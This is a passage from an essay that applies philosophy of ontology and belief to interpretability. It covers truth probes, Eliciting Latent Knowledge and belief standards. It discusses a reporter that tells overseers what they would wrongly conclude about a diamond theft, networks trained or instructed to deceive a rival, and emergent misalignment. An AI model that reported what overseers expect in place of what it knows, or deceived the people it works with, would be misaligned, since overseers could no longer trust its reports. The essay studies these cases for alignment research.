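Philosophers have a similar problem when they ask which things must exist for a theory to be true. A widely held view, which goes back to Quine, is that one can tell from the theory's statements of the form "there is a …". Logicians say that a theory quantifies over the things such statements mention. LeBrun (2025), in *Equivalent Theories and Ontological Commitment*, argues that the view is wrong, because these three claims cannot all be true:

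- Equivalent theories are committed to the same things.
- A theory is committed to exactly the things it quantifies over.
- Equivalent theories can quantify over different things.

LeBrun's main example is the geometry of spacetime. Like Euclidean geometry, it has a version with only points and a version with only lines, and the two are Morita equivalent. If they are the same theory, and a theory is committed to all and only the things it quantifies over, then this theory is committed to points but not lines, and also to lines but not points. LeBrun keeps the claim that they are the same theory, since theories that describe the world in the same way must agree about what exists, and rejects the claim that a theory's commitments are whatever it quantifies over.

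Trying to keep the second claim by counting everything that any equivalent version quantifies over would produce an endless list, because it is easy to define new objects, such as triangles from triples of points. If we counted only what every version quantifies over, nothing would be left, because the two geometries have no objects in common. Barrett and Halvorson suggest that both versions really quantify over the same things in different languages. LeBrun replies that rewording a theory could then never change its commitments, although philosophers often reword claims for this purpose, for example by replacing "there is a hole in the cheese" with a statement about perforations. This reply will not persuade anyone who already doubts that rewording a claim can remove its commitment to holes.

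Jill North thinks one of two such versions may describe reality more directly, which would be a reason to prefer its objects. LeBrun objects that if scientific evidence cannot favour either version, philosophers should not claim to see a difference.

### Reading an ontology off a dictionary

LeBrun does not discuss neural networks, so applying the argument to them is only an analogy. But using a dictionary to determine which concepts a network has requires an assumption much like Quine's, that the network has exactly the concepts that appear as items. The dictionaries {cat, dog} and {pet, dog} can describe the same activity, so the network would both have and lack the concept "pet". Counting the items of all equivalent dictionaries would add endless compounds, and counting only the shared items would leave just "dog".

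The analogy applies only to dictionaries that capture the same information. Real dictionaries often do not, as Leask and colleagues showed by adding items that a smaller dictionary had missed. In such cases, one dictionary is less complete, so deciding which to believe is not a puzzle.

A defender of a single correct list can also reply that some dictionaries are better because the network computes with their items. This is like North's preference for one version of a theory, but LeBrun's objection has less force here because researchers can get further evidence by changing the activity and seeing what the later layers do. In Chanin and colleagues' experiment, for example, the "starts with S" item was inactive on "short", but the network still used the item's direction to name the first letter. A dictionary whose item was active there would have described the computation better.

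Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing stable items from the reconstructed activity harmed the network's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The experiment shows which items matter within one dictionary, but not whether a different dictionary would describe the computation equally well. Descriptions alone are weaker evidence. When the researchers trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, many items still received convincing descriptions, but few reappeared in other runs.

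The reply makes it reasonable to rank dictionaries, but it may not identify a single best one. Suppose a later layer has one unit that makes the word "vet" more likely for both dogs and cats, and another that makes "barks" more likely for dogs. Then "pet" and "dog" are the items that best fit the computation. If a third unit makes "meows" more likely for cats, the network uses "pet", "dog" and "cat", even though any two of them define the third. A list of the concepts the network computes with would have to include all three, which fits Peng and colleagues' finding that large dictionaries contain both broad and narrow items. The list could also change from layer to layer, depending on what the next layer uses.

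In other cases, the network may not use separate items. If later layers respond to a position in a plane, as they might with the circle of weekdays, the network doesn't compute with any particular pair of axes in that plane. The correct entry in the list would be the plane itself, and a tool that can list only single directions will divide the plane differently each time it runs.

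## What the criteria imply for finding a network's beliefs

Even a complete and correct list of a network's concepts would not show what the network believes. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) points out that if the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the network could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". The content of a belief is a whole proposition, which can be true or false, unlike a concept such as "cat".

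### Content and attitude

A belief also involves an attitude toward its content. Someone can believe that an earthquake has happened, want one to happen, or suppose for the sake of argument that one has. These states share a content but lead to different actions, so a researcher who finds "there is an earthquake" represented in a network still has to find out which attitude goes with it. Two representations can therefore match in content without being the same belief.

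Philosophers call the task of working out someone's attitudes from scratch radical interpretation. In 1973 Donald Davidson allowed the interpreter to use only behaviour. David Lewis replied in 1974 by imagining an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl and has to work out what he believes, wants and means. Chalmers proposes a version for computers, in which the interpreter starts from a network's weights, activity, inputs, outputs and history, plus relevant facts about its surroundings. Researchers have nearly all the computational facts about a network, whereas nobody could collect all the physical facts about Karl.

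The interpreter has to work out beliefs and desires together, because actions depend on both. Someone who leaves an umbrella at home may think it won't rain, or may expect rain and enjoy getting wet. Chalmers notes that probes don't obviously extend to goals, because researchers have labelled examples of true statements but no independent record of what a network is trying to do. Researchers who doubt that networks have minds can use a notion of attitude that doesn't require one. Even a thermostat represents the current temperature and has a target temperature, and Chalmers thinks states of this general kind can explain much of what AI systems do.

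With people, one can test beliefs by offering bets. Networks can't collect their winnings and may not care about money, so Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, recommend looking inside. They propose four standards, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: the readings are mostly right on questions whose answers the network should know.
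- Coherence: the readings fit together logically and don't change when someone rewords a statement.
- Uniformity: one way of reading the representation works across different subjects.
- Use: the network relies on the representation, as it would on a belief, when it produces its output.

To test for use, a researcher might ask a network whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. If shifting the network's activity for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false" makes it recommend the newspaper, the representation affects its advice. In Jacqueline Harding's example of singular and plural nouns, the right verb is obvious. Use is harder to test for beliefs, because an honest network and a deceptive one would both benefit from true beliefs but would say different things.

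Herrmann and Levinstein think that neither accuracy nor coherence is enough on its own. Researchers can measure accuracy only on settled questions, where truth coincides with properties such as "true and easy to check online". Uniformity is partly a matter of convenience. A network that tracked truth differently for each subject would still have beliefs in some sense, but researchers could not read them all with one probe.

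### Two readouts that agree on every checkable question

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, describe a case in which accuracy on checkable questions does not help find a network's beliefs. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor forecasts what a camera will show after various sequences of actions, and the system chooses actions whose forecasts look good to people. Some actions would let a thief take the diamond while the camera receives a fake picture of it. The predictor has to take the theft into account to forecast what the camera will show, including after the fake picture ends. Eliciting latent knowledge means getting the predictor to report such facts.

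The obvious method is to add a reporter, which answers questions using the predictor's internal activity, and to train it on cases where people know the answers. Christiano and colleagues worry that this could produce either a direct translator, which converts the predictor's representation of the vault into human terms, or a human simulator, which works out what a person watching the video would conclude. The two give the same answers whenever people judge correctly.

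A toy version shows how little the training data settles. Suppose that two numbers in the predictor matter. The number d is 1 if the diamond is on its pedestal and 0 if it is not, and v is 1 if the video shows it there and 0 if it does not. People label 1,000 cases. In 700 of them both numbers are 1 and the label is "yes", and in 300 both are 0 and the label is "no". The reporter is a probe that calculates

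wd + (1 − w)v

and answers "yes" if the result is above 0.5. Whatever the value of w, the result is 1 in all 700 "yes" cases and 0 in all 300 "no" cases. Now consider a theft that nobody can detect from the video, so that d is 0 and v is 1. The result is 1 − w.

| Reporter | w | Labelled questions right | Result for the theft | "Is the diamond there?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 1 | 1,000 | 0 | No |
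| Equal mixture | 0.5 | 1,000 | 0.5 | Borderline |
| Human simulator | 0 | 1,000 | 1 | Yes |

Another million labelled questions of the same kind would not change this. A fitting method that penalizes large weights would produce the mixture, because w² + (1 − w)² is smallest when w is 0.5. Mistaken labels favor the human simulator over the direct translator. If a fake video had fooled people into answering "yes" in 10 of the 300 cases without a diamond, the human simulator would still score 1,000, but the direct translator would score 990.

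Under the behavioural view, the reporters differ because they give different answers about the theft. Someone with both reporters could see that they disagree, but not which answer matches what the predictor has inferred. Comparing coordinates likewise shows that d and v are different directions, but not which one concerns the diamond.

The causal view is more useful because d and v have different roles in the predictor. Changing v affects only the forecast for the faked part of the video, while changing d affects the forecast for after the fake ends, when the camera shows the real pedestal again. A researcher could therefore change each number, watch the later forecasts, and keep the reporter that depends on d. But in a real network, the researcher would first have to find d among thousands of numbers, which is again the ontology identification problem.

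A reporter can also respond to the predictor's activity for the wrong reason. One proposal for avoiding human simulators was to reward reporters whose answers vary more. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a counterexample: a human simulator that uses the predictor's activity as a random seed to choose among the situations that fit the video. Its answers vary with that activity but do not track what happened to the diamond.

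The theorem about natural latents can show that a direct translation exists, but it assumes that the person and the predictor make the same predictions. Their predictions differ after the theft, because the person expects to see a diamond when the fake ends, while the predictor predicts an empty pedestal. The theorem also doesn't show that training would find the translator.

On the view that no formal match determines content, the human simulator's answer is a mistake because people built the reporter to say where the diamond is. But that purpose doesn't show what the reporter has learned. Its training history doesn't either, because d and v explain its success on the 1,000 questions equally well. Of the five views, only the causal one offers a test that could identify the direct translator, and that test requires finding the right variable first.

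### The search for a truth direction

Researchers have looked for a simpler kind of latent knowledge, a single direction in activity space that separates true statements from false ones. In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues tried to find it without labels by searching for a readout that gives a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to about 1. This method can be applied even to questions nobody can answer, such as whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even.

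Many different readouts can be coherent. If one gives a statement 0.9 and its negation 0.1, a readout with every answer reversed gives 0.1 and 0.9, which also add up to 1. A readout of what most Westerners believe would be coherent too, as Herrmann and Levinstein argued. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues made a similar objection in 2023.

Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell used labels instead, but their examples contained no negations. When Levinstein and Herrmann added statements like "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. Training on some other negated statements didn't fix the problem.

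In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attributed probes' failures on negated statements to the networks rather than to the probes. They trained probes on positive statements about six topics in eight Llama networks, then tested them on negated ones. The probes generalized to negated statements on no topics in the two weakest networks, four in the middle group and all six in the strongest. When the researchers gave a network random weights, the probes scored close to chance, so these simple probes had not created the pattern.

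However, Bao and colleagues set a low standard for success, counting any AUROC above 0.5. AUROC is the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen true statement a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. A perfect probe scores 1, guessing scores 0.5, and a probe that always ranks statements backwards scores 0. Their results show that stronger networks treat truth more consistently across negation, but they don't show that these networks have one reliable truth direction.

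### Directions that change with layer and task

When two probes find different directions, the network might have two beliefs, one belief in two coordinate systems, or no belief of the relevant kind. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, provide several cases where we can ask which of these is true. They fitted probes at every layer of four Llama and Gemma networks with roughly 2 to 9 billion weights. The statements they used included simple facts about cities, negations, counts such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", and sums with up to three operations.

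In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, probes fitted on simple facts were almost perfect on such facts from layer 4, but between layers 4 and 10 they ranked negated statements almost exactly backwards. A direction for "this city and this country belong together" would behave this way, because it would give a high reading for "Paris is in France" and a low one for "Paris is not in Australia", although both are true. By the middle layers, probes fitted on the same facts also handled negations correctly. The early direction therefore probably does not represent a belief about the whole statement, even though it passes every test that uses only positive statements.

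In 2024, Lennart Bürger and colleagues proposed that networks encode truth with two directions, one that works for all statements and one that reverses when a statement is negated. Poulis and colleagues found that the relative strength of the two directions depends on the layer. At layer 7, the reversing direction explained about 38% of the variation related to truth and the general one about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger's group had studied, each explained about a third, and the general direction dominated in later layers. The two directions seem to belong to different stages of working out one answer, so there is little reason to count them as two beliefs.

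Instructions also affected the probes. When the researchers put "Is the following correct?" before simple facts, probes trained on the new activity were nearly perpendicular to the old ones at many layers. The network and the layer were the same, so the layer's coordinates had not changed. But the angle is weak evidence of two beliefs, because each probe for simple facts learned from 1,116 examples in a space of 4,096 dimensions, where many different directions can separate the examples perfectly. Running the old probe on the new activity is more informative. Its performance on these facts fell sharply at some layers but not at others. The network might encode one belief differently in the two contexts, but showing this would require evidence that later layers use both encodings in the same way.

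The results for counting suggest a deeper difference. A probe fitted on statements about two cities scored 0.57 on statements about five, while a probe fitted on the five-city statements scored 0.82. Poulis and colleagues think the network handles two cities by comparing two facts rather than by counting. If so, it may use separate processes for the two kinds of statement, with no common representation of truth at that layer. Poulis and colleagues didn't compare the probes with the networks' answers, so it is unknown whether the networks use any of these directions.

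### Probes that invert when a network deceives

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) studied a case that resembles the vault and in which the researcher can check the final answer. The prompt gives a network a secret bit, 0 or 1. The network should report the bit truthfully to an ally and give a rival the opposite value. It replies with a letter, and the meanings of the letters change on every trial, so a probe can't succeed by learning which letter stands for each value.

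| Listener | Secret bit | Answer the task requires |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

On ally trials, the secret bit and the required answer are identical, so fitting a probe for one is the same as fitting it for the other. On rival trials the labels are opposites, so the probe's AUROC for the secret bit and its AUROC for the required answer add up to 1.

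In networks told to deceive rivals, probes fitted only on ally trials scored 0.015 for the secret bit in Gemma 2 9B and 0.019 in Qwen2.5 14B. In Gemma networks that had learned to deceive through rewards, they averaged 0.006. Probes fitted on both ally and rival trials scored 1.000 on the same activity in every one of these networks, so the secret bit could still be read from it. From the low scores alone, a researcher might have concluded that the networks had hidden or discarded the truth. The probes fitted on both kinds of trial had about twice as many examples, including labelled rival trials, so the experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from separating the two labels.

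The old and new probes gave opposite rankings for the same activity, so they cannot be the same belief expressed in two coordinate systems. The old probe seemed to track the answer the network was about to give, while the new one tracked the secret bit.

It is doubtful that the new probe found a belief either, because the prompt states the bit and the probe could be reading a stored copy. Jayabahu tested this with prompts from which a network had to infer the bit by comparing two numbers. In an instructed Gemma network, the probe was at chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 in later layers, which makes simple copying less likely there. But in a reward-trained Gemma network, probes fitted on stated bits scored as low as 0.282 on inferred bits, although newly fitted probes reached 1.000.

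There was also little evidence that the networks use the bit. In one reward-trained Gemma network, pushing activity along the new direction made at most 2 of 1,000 answers to rivals truthful. A similar push had some effect in a Qwen network, but only at a much larger strength, and it might simply have favoured one answer. Jayabahu claims only that the bit is decodable, not that the networks believe or use it.

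A further experiment shows how refitting a probe can make a network's beliefs appear to change. Jayabahu gave one Llama network 14 variants of the instructions and fitted a new probe for each. On rival trials, these probes scored from 0.080 to 1.000, while a single fixed probe, fitted on another version of the instructions, scored from 0.875 to 1.000 across the same 14 variants. For one variant, both probes were perfect on ally trials, but on rival trials the new probe scored 0.080 and the fixed probe scored 0.986. Someone who looked only at the refitted probes could have mistaken a difference between probes for a difference in what the network represented.

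### What a network says in character

The deception experiments don't show whether a network that asserts something false has come to believe it. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) studied this question by having Llama 3.3 70B play ten historical figures and five generic characters from past eras. For each character, they collected 120 claims that are false today but that the character would have accepted. Darwin, for example, would have agreed that a "luminiferous aether" transmits light waves.

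The researchers measured how far training moved a truth probe's readings for such claims, on a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. They also had the network assert each claim and then told it that many experts disagree. In a separate test, they asked it questions whose answers depended on the claim.

| Training | Change in probe reading | Stood by the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
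|---|---|---|---|
| Answers written in character | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Deeper character training | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Emergent misalignment is harmful behaviour across many areas that appears after narrow training, in this case on bad medical advice. The last row uses different claims from the others. Its probe figure covers only denials of historical atrocities and endorsements of the people responsible, while the percentages cover a wider set of statements.

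Networks trained on answers in character identified themselves as the character 98% of the time, yet their probe readings barely changed and they usually gave up the claim when challenged. The simplest explanation is that such a network represents the claim and states it without believing it. Deeper character training, which also teaches the network to describe itself as the character, produced something closer to belief. Across individual claims, the network was more likely to maintain a claim when challenged if its probe reading was higher, though the correlation was only 0.21.

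These changes in training also rotated the truth direction. The cosine between the original direction and the refitted one was about 0.58 after emergent misalignment and averaged 0.40 after deeper character training. The apparent changes in belief might therefore be only changes in coordinates. For emergent misalignment, the original probe showed at least as large a shift as the refitted probe did, so refitting did not create the shift. For deeper character training, both probes showed that old falsehoods had moved towards "true". Only the refitted probe showed modern truths moving towards "false", but the network also denied such truths more often, so the evidence that it had stopped believing them depends more on its behaviour than on the probe.

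The results seem to conflict with those from Gemma 3, where a few turns of conversation moved false answers to the "factual" side. The two studies used different networks, prompts and statements, so role-play may affect truth readings only in some settings. Sturgeon and colleagues also warn that their probe might track how coherent or likely a statement is, rather than whether the network believes it.

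### Confidence over the course of a conversation

If a network has one degree of belief in its answer, different measures of confidence should move together. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, tested this with 200 trivia questions and Qwen2.5 7B. After the first answer, the user sent a second message, and Tran recorded four measures before and after it:

- the confidence that the network stated
- the probability it gave to the words of its answer
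- the reading of a probe that Tran had fitted to separate right from wrong first answers and then left unchanged
- the probability it gave to "true" when asked whether its answer was true

The table shows the average changes.

| Second message | Stated confidence | Probability of the words | Probe | Probability of "true" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for the answer again | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | +0.01 |
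| Objects and offers a wrong answer | −0.17 | +0.02 | −0.03 | −0.26 |
| Objects and offers the right answer | −0.15 | +0.09 | +0.17 | 0.00 |

Asking again gave the network no new evidence, yet one measure fell, two rose and one hardly moved. At most one of the four can directly measure a single underlying belief. The measures may correspond to different attitudes towards the same content, such as judging an answer true and being committed to repeating it.

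The probe's behaviour is the most relevant to truth directions. Its reading rose when the network changed from a wrong answer to the right one and fell when the network abandoned a right answer, as a truth probe's should. But it also rose by an average of 0.38 when the network repeated a wrong answer. Tran concludes that the probe follows the answer the network keeps rather than the truth. This result held on questions left out of the fitting for Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B, but not for four other networks.

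A high reading for a wrong answer would count against the probe as a measure of truth, but not necessarily of belief, since beliefs can be false. The repeated errors were stable in the way false beliefs often are. Of 81 wrong answers that survived one repetition, starting a new conversation corrected none, while telling the network the right answer corrected between 75% and 95%, depending on the wording. It is harder to explain why repetition alone should strengthen a belief. A representation of "this is my settled answer" would explain the rise in the probe's reading more simply. Tran did not change the activity to find out what the network uses it for.

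### What a researcher must show

A researcher might claim to have found one belief twice in two conversations, at two layers or in two networks. The evidence for such a claim should include the following:

1. A statement, made in advance, of the proposition, the attitude and the permitted changes of coordinates. For two layers or two networks, it should also specify what kind of map may connect them.
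2. Tests on cases where truth differs from its likely substitutes, including the answer the task requires, the answer most people would give and the answer a person watching the same evidence would reach. If no such cases are available, the researcher can claim only that the probes agree on checkable questions.
3. Coherent readings in both settings when statements are negated, reworded or combined.
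4. Results for the first probe carried over unchanged, or through a map fitted on separate examples, alongside results for a newly fitted probe. Networks with random weights and probes fitted on shuffled labels should fail the same tests.
5. Interventions that have matching effects in both settings. Changing the reading for "umbrellas help keep people dry" should change the advice about what to take into the rain, as well as the answer to a true-or-false question.
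6. Evidence that the attitude is belief in both settings, rather than supposition, role-play or commitment to an answer. The network should reason from the proposition in new tasks, continue to do so when it is no longer playing a character, and respond to evidence against it more than to a request to repeat itself.
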